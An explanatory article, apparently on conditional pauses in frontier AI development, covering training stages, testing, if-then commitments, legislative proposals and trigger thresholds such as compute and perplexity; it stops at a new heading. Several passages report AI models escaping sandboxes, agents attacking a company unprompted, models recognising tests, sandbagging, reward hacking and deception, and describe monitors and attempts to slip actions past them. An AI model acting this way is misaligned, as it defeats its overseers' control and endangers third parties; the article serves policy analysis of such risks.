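# Conditional pauses in AI development: testing, auditor access, incident reporting and withheld capabilities

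## How a frontier model is built, tested and put to use

A conditional pause in AI development halts a named activity, such as training a model or releasing it to the public, when a stated trigger occurs, and ends when the developer passes a stated test. Proposals for such pauses concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A single general-purpose model can write text, produce software and operate a computer, whereas older systems each did one job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies attempt it.

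A model is a very large network of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons in the brain. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The finished model is in practice a file of weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computer chips can run the model and train away its safety measures, so developers guard the weights closely.

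### From pretraining to general release

Suppose a company is building a new model called Heron. Engineers first collect and clean the data. In pretraining, they feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

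The company can postpone this run, or stop it midway, save the weights and resume later. Engineers can give idle chips other work, so the company probably loses more from the delay than from unused hardware. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On his figures, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. He has an interest in making the delay look substantial, and the size of the lead is his own estimate. Another drawback of stopping this early is that nobody can test Heron yet, so any reason for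 stopping has to come from earlier models or from the state of the company's security.

The best-known technique in post-training, which follows pretraining, is reinforcement learning, in which Heron attempts tasks and the training software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A computer can check answers in mathematics or programming, while rewards for qualities such as helpfulness come from human preferences. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, which gives them natural places to stop. Post-training takes less computing power than pretraining, but according to Bengio and colleagues a growing share of capability gains comes from it. Much of the progress would therefore continue if only pretraining were paused.

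Reinforcement learning can also be dangerous in itself, because a model learning to use a computer has to act on one. Developers confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no route to outside systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment, and *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (PYMNTS) added that its largest planned training run was still on hold. A pause at this stage delays the product and slows research, but does not degrade the base model.

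Once Heron works well enough, the company's own staff start using it. This is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) defines as the deployment of AI systems within the companies developing them. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. For GPT-5, the only known figure is that outside testers had access for three weeks, so the full period of internal use may have been longer.

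It would be easy to take internal use for a safe rehearsal. Delaney and colleagues give reasons for thinking it can be riskier than public use:

- Internal models often have access to the training infrastructure, the company's code, its security controls and the weights themselves.
- Some staff work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters that the public gets.
- Outsiders see very little of what happens.

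The company can withdraw Heron from all staff, or bar it from some kinds of work while allowing others. Engineers then have to use an older model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes how developers increasingly rely on their best models for machine-learning engineering and AI research, so losing access to the newest one becomes more disruptive each year. Customers keep everything they already had. Because internal use is private, an internal pause is hard for anyone outside the company to confirm.

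Next, the company may give Heron to a limited set of users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several arrangements between no release and full release, including gradual release, gated access, and hosted access, where the model stays on the provider's machines. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners. At this stage a company can freeze the number of users, cut off a particular customer or hold back one ability. By doing so, it gives up early revenue and evidence from outside use. If the model is good at finding security flaws, the partners who would have repaired those flaws also have to wait.

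After general release, anyone can use Heron through an app or through a programming interface on which other companies build products. If the weights stay on the company's servers, the company can still add filters or switch the model off, but doing so loses sales and breaks its customers' products. If the company publishes the weights for download, it cannot recall the copies, so any pause has to come before publication. Even when the model is available only through an interface, other developers can train a cheaper model on its answers, a technique known as distillation.

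Stopping general release does not reduce the risks of internal use. A company may announce that it is holding back a model while hundreds of its engineers use it every day. The word "pause" can refer to any of these stages. In late 2026, for example, besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic pushed back the full internal deployment of one model and paused the general release of new ones, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

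### Agents and autonomy

While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next, an agent pursues a goal over many steps, making a plan, using a tool, reading the result and planning again. Both may run on the same model. They differ in the surrounding software, or scaffolding, which gives the agent such things as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer.

Autonomy is how much a system may do without a person approving each step. It depends on the length of the task, the tools, the permissions and the oversight. Suppose an engineer asks Heron why a program keeps crashing. Heron explains, and she fixes the program herself. If she gives it access to the files, Heron can fix the program while she approves each change. If she leaves it running overnight with a browser and a password for the company's servers, it may take thousands of steps before anyone checks its work.

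The system can do far more in the last case than in the first, both helpful and harmful, even though its weights are identical. More computing power at the time of use has a similar effect, since many current models solve harder problems when they can work through more intermediate steps. Capability expansion, meaning any step that lets AI do more, therefore has to include new tools, wider permissions and additional users as well as new training runs.

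Task length, tools and permissions also amplify one another's effects. A longer task gives a model more attempts at getting past an obstacle, its tools determine what those attempts can reach, and its permissions affect how much damage a bad attempt does. OpenAI described the first effect in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which discusses a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models tended to stop at a technical barrier and return to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes tried to get outside its sandbox.

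Long tasks also weaken ordinary oversight. Many safety controls check one action at a time and block it or ask the user for approval, but a series of individually acceptable actions can still lead to a result the user would never have agreed to. To address this, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. The first version was deliberately conservative, and the company has since been tuning it to reduce needless interruptions.

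### Three kinds of test

Whether Heron should move to its next stage depends on evidence, most of which comes from tests. People in the field call nearly all of these tests "evaluations", although some differ greatly from others.

**Capability tests** measure what a model can do. Testers may ask Heron to find flaws in software, help plan a laboratory procedure or carry out AI research. They often use a helpful-only version, because a refusal would hide the underlying ability. According to the CBS News report *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team stress-tests each new version of Claude. The team concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and also checks how much the model can do on its own. Anthropic's later *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists four catastrophic risks that mandatory tests should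 address: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research.

A high score on such a test is fairly solid evidence that a model has the capability being tested, provided that it did not see the questions in training. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because performance varies with the wording of the request and the examples chosen. Testers therefore struggle to show with high confidence that a model cannot do something dangerous. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

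**Propensity tests** examine what a model tends to do when it has a choice. One method is the honeypot, a staged situation in which misbehaviour looks easy and unobserved. Testers can also search records of ordinary use for unwanted actions and for reward hacking, in which the model earns a good score without doing the task. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. OpenAI also found that its existing evaluations had missed behaviour in its long-running model that staff then saw during limited internal use. The company built new tests from those failures.

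**Safeguard tests** check how well a model's safeguards work. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its actions, isolating it from other systems, or protecting its weights from theft. Developers increasingly layer several safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) calls defence in depth. Testers attack these safeguards, for instance by trying to talk the model out of its refusals or hide a forbidden action from the monitor.

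OpenAI, for example, checked its new monitoring by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is useful but modest support for the safeguards, because the sample was small, the model may not have attempted the same actions again, and OpenAI evaluated the results itself.

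Delaney and colleagues similarly organise their advice on risk reports around means, motive and opportunity, terms borrowed from criminal investigation. The fit is loose, because their "opportunity" also includes the jobs and permissions a company has given the model. But the scheme shows why no single result is enough to judge the risk. A company might reasonably keep using a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards are strong, or a model with limited abilities if its safeguards are weak. Using a very capable model with untested safeguards is much harder to defend.

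### Who does what

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build the models, run most of the tests and usually decide whether to proceed. Independent evaluators examine models and company practices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is the evaluator that appears most often in the events of 2026. Public institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute give governments their own technical expertise and test models from the leading companies. Regulators enforce laws including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, but sets no minimum standard for what the plan must achieve.

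### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Calls to pause AI go back at least to 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says he thinks they made little sense at the time because models could not yet act coherently as agents, so researchers would have learned little about controlling them from the extra time. By the autumn of 2026 that had changed. Agents had reached real systems without permission, most prominently in the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI's agents attacked a company without being asked to. Models were also helping to build their successors. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI itself. The Los Angeles Times reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk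 had all called for a slower pace by mid-September. None of them proposed stopping altogether. Altman expected progress to stay rapid but be slower than it could be, because monitoring systems and arguing that they are safe take significant resources, which he considered well worth spending.

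## What makes a pause conditional

A complete rule for a conditional pause has five parts:

- The trigger is the finding or event that starts the pause.
- The scope is the activity that stops.
- The exit condition is what the developer must show before that activity may resume.
- The judge is the person or body that decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the developer has met the exit condition.
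- The default is what happens when the evidence is unclear.

Suppose Heron's developer adopts such a rule. If Heron gets out of its sandbox, the company stops reinforcement learning on it and stops staff from using it. The pause ends once Heron has completed, without escaping again, 3,000 test tasks similar to the one in which it escaped. An outside evaluator decides whether Heron has passed, and the pause continues while the evaluator is unsure.

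The default outcome when evidence is unclear can matter as much as the test. Heron might complete all 3,000 tasks, but the evaluator might suspect that it behaved well because it recognised them as tests. Under this rule, the pause would continue. If the rule instead let work resume unless the evaluator proved a fault within thirty days, that suspicion would not be enough to keep Heron paused. Evidence can be just as unclear when a company is deciding whether to start a pause, since a log entry might show either an escape or a logging fault. A cautious company would stop on suspicion and restart only on good evidence, while one that feared losing weeks to false alarms would want to know more before stopping.

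### If-then commitments

The best-known way to write such rules is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if necessary until they are.

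Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The trigger, or "tripwire," is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer could deploy such a model only if determined users would reliably fail to get that advice, and could store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that couldn't manage this should not deploy or even keep the model, so Karnofsky expects developers to stop further development at the first warning signs, before a model reaches the tripwire.

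By mid-2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a framework of roughly this kind. OpenAI would continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was rated "high" or lower, on a scale that went up to "critical". Anthropic set security and misuse-prevention standards for each level of capability. Google DeepMind also said it would pause development if safeguards were not ready. But it decided case by case which safeguards a capability required, so an outsider could not have known in advance what would end a pause there.

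### Pauses of other kinds

The open letter of March 2023 proposed something close to a fixed-term pause. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The text reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The minimum length of such a pause is set in advance, so the labs would have had to wait six months even if researchers had made models safe by the third, and the minimum would have expired even if researchers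 had learned nothing.

An indefinite moratorium has no stated test that would end it. In March 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. The halt would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law and explicitly lifted it, as WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* reports. The proposal names an event that would end the halt but no test, because the law would have to ensure "the safety and prosperity of the American people", and no finding about AI could oblige Congress to agree that a law did so.

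Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, usually meaning AI that surpasses human abilities across the board. The bill would make that ban permanent and temporarily pause work on less extreme systems, defined in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* as those trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according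 to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The House and Senate versions went to committee.

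A general slowdown is different again. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 called for one, and Amodei took up the phrase in September. In his version, training and technical progress continue, but companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. On 30 November he repeated that he considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Common Dreams, however, the legislation he outlined that day would let the government block unsafe models and would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. A company that failed to meet a threshold would be in a conditional pause.

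| Proposal | Trigger | Scope | Exit condition | Judge | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment (Karnofsky's example) | A model nears the ability to guide someone through building a weapon of mass destruction | Deployment, storage and probably further development | Strong enough misuse protection and security | The company or a regulator | Stop early, at warning signs |
| Open letter, 2023 | None; starts at once | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months pass | The labs, or governments if the labs fail to act | None, since evidence does not affect the length |
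| Data-centre moratorium | Passage of the bill | Building and upgrading AI data centres | A further law that lifts it | Congress | Halt continues |
| Superintelligence bill: pause | Passage of the bill | Training, changing or newly deploying systems above 10²⁵ operations | Department staffed and rules issued | Probably the department itself | Pause continues |
| Superintelligence bill: ban | Passage of the bill | Developing or deploying superintelligence | None | The department, as enforcer | Ban also covers some "precursor" abilities |
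| Pacing (Amodei's September plan) | None; continuous | The speed of capability gains | None overall; each model needs adequate safeguards | Companies, with outside evaluators checking | Left open |

Only the end of the pause in the superintelligence bill is conditional. The pause would start whether or not any model had shown a dangerous ability, and it would end once the government had made the progress the bill specifies. Companies therefore could not shorten it by making their models safer. An administration opposed to the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the new department empty, or end it quickly with weak rules.

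A permanent ban needs no exit condition, but regulators still have to know which systems it covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals human reasoning. If he is right, the ban as summarised might already apply to a product in use. The Standard describes the introduced bill more narrowly, as covering AI that surpasses humans in most fields. However, Roll Call lists the ability to deceive humans among the banned precursors, and current models can already do that. Depending on how the department interpreted that wording, the ban could immediately halt existing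 systems.

### When nobody can meet the exit condition

Suppose Heron's developer had promised to resume work only after proving that Heron would never escape again. The rule would still have a trigger, a scope and a judge, but testing could never satisfy its exit condition, so the company would have committed to an indefinite pause, perhaps unintentionally. After *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The original 3,000 clean tasks support a rate below one in 1,000, and three million would support a rate below one in a million, but no number of trials can show that the rate is zero. These figures also assume that the tests resemble real use and that Heron does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

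Something similar could happen with a statement supported by Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. This is an exit condition of a sort, but researchers disagree about far smaller questions, and the statement does not specify how much agreement would be enough. If a tenth of experts still objected, the two sides could disagree about whether that was consensus or serious doubt.

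Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, criticises standards as high as formal proof or near-total consensus in an essay on restraining AI development, because waiting also does harm. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. He also assumes a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Assuming safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or individual lives.

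Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve that for the first few years, though maybe not for decades. He contrasts this with an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only people alive today and favoured a delay of a few years at most. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point, so a regulator could not use these numbers as an exit test, but the reasoning is still useful when writing one. A pause of a given length has the same drawbacks whether or not researchers are still learning, but it adds much safety only if they are, so whoever applies the test should consider how fast the risk is falling as well as how large it is.

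### The case for waiting for a trigger

Supporters of conditional pauses argue first that they cost developers less. A developer whose models never approach a tripwire pays for little more than testing, whereas the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have applied to every lab at once. Supporters add that patients, businesses and scientists would keep getting better models until there was a specific reason to pause.

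However, the danger may come before the pause is triggered. Testers may miss an ability, a model may hide it, or a model may do harm during training, before the finished version is tested. The company also has to notice that the condition for a pause has been met. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out in July. A rule requiring a pause when a model escapes would have had no effect during that time.

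Conditional pauses usually include a buffer, so that the pause begins before a model has the dangerous capability. If testers believe that a model would need to master twenty skills to copy itself across the internet, the rule can require a pause at ten. Karnofsky recommends triggering the pause on signs that a dangerous capability is near, partly because most practical tests are easier than the real task. A buffer works well when abilities grow gradually and testers can measure them, but it offers less protection against a sudden jump or an ability the model conceals. A wider buffer also causes more false alarms, which halt development before any real risk appears and reduce the advantage of making the pause conditional.

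A further argument is that people can agree more easily on a rule before anyone has reached the trigger. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them in fifty years can sign the same if-then commitment. The first expects it to require strong safeguards soon, and the second expects it to require little beyond tests. Neither has to give up anything on the day of signing, whereas a company about to release a model knows how much money it would lose by pausing. Some leaders add a condition about their competitors. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing.

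People may reinterpret a commitment when the time comes to act on it. One way to detect this is to imagine what a careful company would have committed to in 2020 and hold it to that text today. It might have promised to stop if a model deceived its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done those things, or come close, and development has continued. A company could reply that the old triggers were crude, and that staged deception in a laboratory has turned out to be less alarming than people expected. That will sometimes be true, but a company with a product to sell has a strong incentive to believe it. If a rule applies only when everyone agrees the danger is definite, it will lead to very few pauses.

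Written promises have not been enough to guarantee a pause. The announcement from Sanders's office lists pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if safeguards fell short, and complains that none had taken meaningful steps to honour them. That was too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. But no outsider could have forced the company to stop or to stay stopped. Precise thresholds and an independent judge would leave less room for reinterpretation. The best arguments for an unconditional rule are that a ban on training above a fixed size would leave even less room and can be explained in one sentence.

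### Making use of the time

A trigger can also time the pause for when researchers can learn the most from it. Amodei thinks 2023 was too early, and compares safety research on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can observe those behaviours and try to correct them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spend it on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

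Amodei is persuasive about laboratory research, but Carlsmith notes that a society could also use a pause to prepare for advanced AI in other ways or to strengthen the rules. International agreements often take years to negotiate, and governments that started in 2023 would have been further along by 2026. Amodei's argument therefore supports pausing research now better than it supports having done nothing then. He also runs a company that was growing quickly in those years and would have lost a good deal by stopping.

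Progress in algorithms is a more serious difficulty, because even when training stops, researchers can still find methods that need less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the computing power of a leader that has paused would close the gap in about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years. At the ends of the estimated range, the tenfold gap would close in 17 months or in nearly four years.

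The same arithmetic weakens any fixed limit on computing power. A year after the superintelligence bill took effect, a developer might use about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁵, roughly a third as many, and stay outside the pause. That is presumably why the bill would have the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year.

A pause might slow these improvements, because a regulator could restrict the computing power that researchers need for experiments, but AI systems that do research might speed them up. Carlsmith guesses that a large group of countries could hold back dangerous development for at least a few years, but that algorithmic progress may well defeat a pause lasting decades. If so, the timing of a pause matters a great deal, and a well-chosen trigger would let researchers spend those few years on models worth studying. Developers would also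 end the pause with better methods than they had at the start, so the first model they train afterwards would need testing from scratch, because it could be much stronger than the one that passed the exit test.

### If no test is good enough

Some critics think the approach fails because no existing test could justify continuing development. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, made this objection to Amodei's November proposals. According to Common Dreams, they argue that scientists and regulators do not know how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future, so judging models case by case could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". On this view, an exit condition is either too hard to meet or too weak to be meaningful, and AI development should halt without one.

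Carlsmith distinguishes two jobs that a system of restraint may have to do, stopping dangerous work (red-lighting) and approving the next step once it is safe enough (green-lighting). A system that only red-lights is simpler, and he accepts that it could be worth having if the danger were extreme. But he doubts that it would last for decades, because many groups could try to build AI, governments change, and secret research on algorithms is hard to detect. If it collapsed after ten years with no safety research on real models, developers would resume knowing little more about how to proceed than when they stopped. He prefers restraint that applies at each new level of capability, with conditions for advancing that developers have some chance of meeting.

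This is a good reason to keep looking for a test, but it does not supply one. Until a credible test exists, the effect of a conditional pause depends mostly on its default. If the default is to stay paused, the rule gives Westover and Sheffield nearly everything they want for now, while allowing development to resume if the science improves. If the default is to resume, their warning about approval stamps is hard to answer.

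Green-lighting also requires a judge everyone trusts. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about finding one within a single country. A company could submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to a regulator that keeps the company's secrets. The regulator would build no AI itself, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making any, so it would not concentrate control of AI in its own hands.

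The same arrangement is much harder between rivals such as the United States and China. An American developer would have to show an international body its most valuable methods, and a single leak could help a secret Chinese project catch up. The two countries could share everything, but the leader would give up its advantage in algorithms. They could merge their work into one project, but that would concentrate enormous power in it, which is Carlsmith's most prominent worry about restraint in general. Or they could agree to stop without a procedure for restarting. That agreement would probably be the easiest to write, so an international pause is more likely than a domestic one to end up indefinite.

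## Choosing the threshold that triggers a pause

A conditional pause needs a measurable trigger. Proposals use four main measures: the computing power used in training, a particular dangerous ability, a general capability score, and an estimate of risk. A rule can combine them, for instance by using an easy measure to decide which models need a more demanding test.

| Quantity | What it measures | Who can check it | How it errs |
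|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train a model | An auditor with records of chip use, even before training starts | Misses efficient models and gains made after pretraining; stops large, weak ones |
| Named dangerous ability | Performance on tasks such as weapons advice or hacking | Specialist testers with access to the model | Misses abilities that nobody tested for or that the model hides |
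| General capability score | Results across many benchmarks, or skill at predicting text | Auditors who can run a shared test on internal models | Can stay flat while danger grows, or improve without new danger |
| Estimated risk | Probability of a stated harm over a stated period | Assessors with wide access to the company | Depends on judgement, so assessors may disagree widely |

### Training compute

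A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable weight) per token (a word or piece of a word). If Heron had 200 billion parameters and learned from 10 trillion tokens, training would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the limit in Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill. The company knows this figure before training starts, whereas every other trigger requires testing a model or guessing about one that does not exist yet. An auditor can compare the figure with the number of chips and the hours they ran.

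But the figure is a poor measure of what Heron can do. A developer with better algorithms, or one that distilled Heron's answers into a cheaper model, could get many of the same abilities while staying far below the limit. A company that trains inefficiently could reach the limit with a fairly weak model.

These errors matter less if crossing the threshold triggers a test rather than an immediate pause. Amodei proposed this in June 2026, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). Outside testers would examine every frontier model above a compute threshold, and the government could block an unsafe release. Testing would be the only delay for a large but harmless model. A dangerous model below the threshold would still be missed.

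### Named dangerous abilities

A trigger can instead specify the ability that people fear. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggested six:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state programme with moderate resources deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for the same effect
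- greatly improving the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research itself.

Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He also wanted abilities that might emerge fairly soon and would need difficult safeguards. If a quick, cheap fix exists, a developer can apply it without needing a tripwire. He thought large-scale fraud was a weaker candidate for a similar reason, since banks might improve detection after early incidents, before the losses became enormous.

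Such an ability is hard to turn into a precise threshold. In the company policies Karnofsky quoted, Google DeepMind's threshold was "significantly enabling a non-expert" to develop known biological threats. OpenAI's referred to "meaningfully improved assistance", and Anthropic's referred to access that would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Two testers could watch the same session and disagree about whether Heron's help was meaningful.

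Karnofsky proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle. For example, Heron might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Testers could then design tests that are easier to run and measure skills the full task requires. A model that failed those would almost certainly fail the limit eval. If Heron passed the limit eval, it might still lack the ability outside the laboratory, but no practical test could show whether it did. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume that Heron probably has the ability.

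OpenAI revised its thresholds in April 2025, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development. In each area, OpenAI works out how severe harm could come about and derives measurable thresholds from that, according to its *Preparedness Framework*.

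The levels apply to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved persuasion, one of Karnofsky's six, out of the framework and now handles it through product rules and investigations of misuse. It put long-range autonomy, sandbagging and self-replication into a research category because they did not yet meet its criteria, one of which is that the risk must be measurable. Under that version, a model could become much better at working alone for days without reaching a level that required new safeguards, if its scores in the three tracked areas stayed low. Any list of abilities will have gaps like this because it includes only dangers that somebody has thought of and learned to test.

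### Perplexity as a common yardstick

OpenAI tried to fill those gaps with a proposal in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the technical side in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November. He argues that developers train a network to predict text and then find out what it can do, rather than designing most of its abilities one by one. He would therefore measure how well it predicts text.

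The test uses text that the model did not see in training. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of *n* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = exp(log-perplexity)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and Heron gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the log-perplexity is ln(64)/3, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, Heron's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

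On OpenAI's main test set, which comes from its internal codebase, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and that model. Because this difference compounds with each token, the later model gives a typical 100-token passage from the test set about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

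Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he doesn't know what they will be. His main reason for wanting a limit soon is that he thinks AI could produce an avalanche of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned the idea into two principles, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. The first, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, is that AI's intelligence relative to people should be limited, even if the AI is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something they cannot understand. The limits could move as confidence in safety, security and alignment grows, and as people become more capable. The second is that developers should demonstrate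 sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold.

OpenAI has not proposed any numbers, but suppose the leading companies set the first limit at a log-perplexity of 0.70. A company whose model reached that limit would stop there until it had shown that it could monitor such a model reliably. The companies might then move the limit to 0.66 and agree on what they would have to show next. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit or date. He also did not specify what the safety milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

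The proposal specifies a unit for the trigger and what the exit condition concerns, but not who would judge whether that condition is met. This is a serious omission because the limits are supposed to change. Companies will most want to relax a limit just as they are about to reach it, and they can easily claim to be more confident in safety. Somebody other than the companies should probably have to approve each change.

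OpenAI has a commercial reason to want common limits. It says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and a shared rule would place the same burden on its rivals. But OpenAI also showed those rivals where it stood by publishing its scores, which makes its proposal more credible than an appeal for restraint alone.

### What perplexity misses

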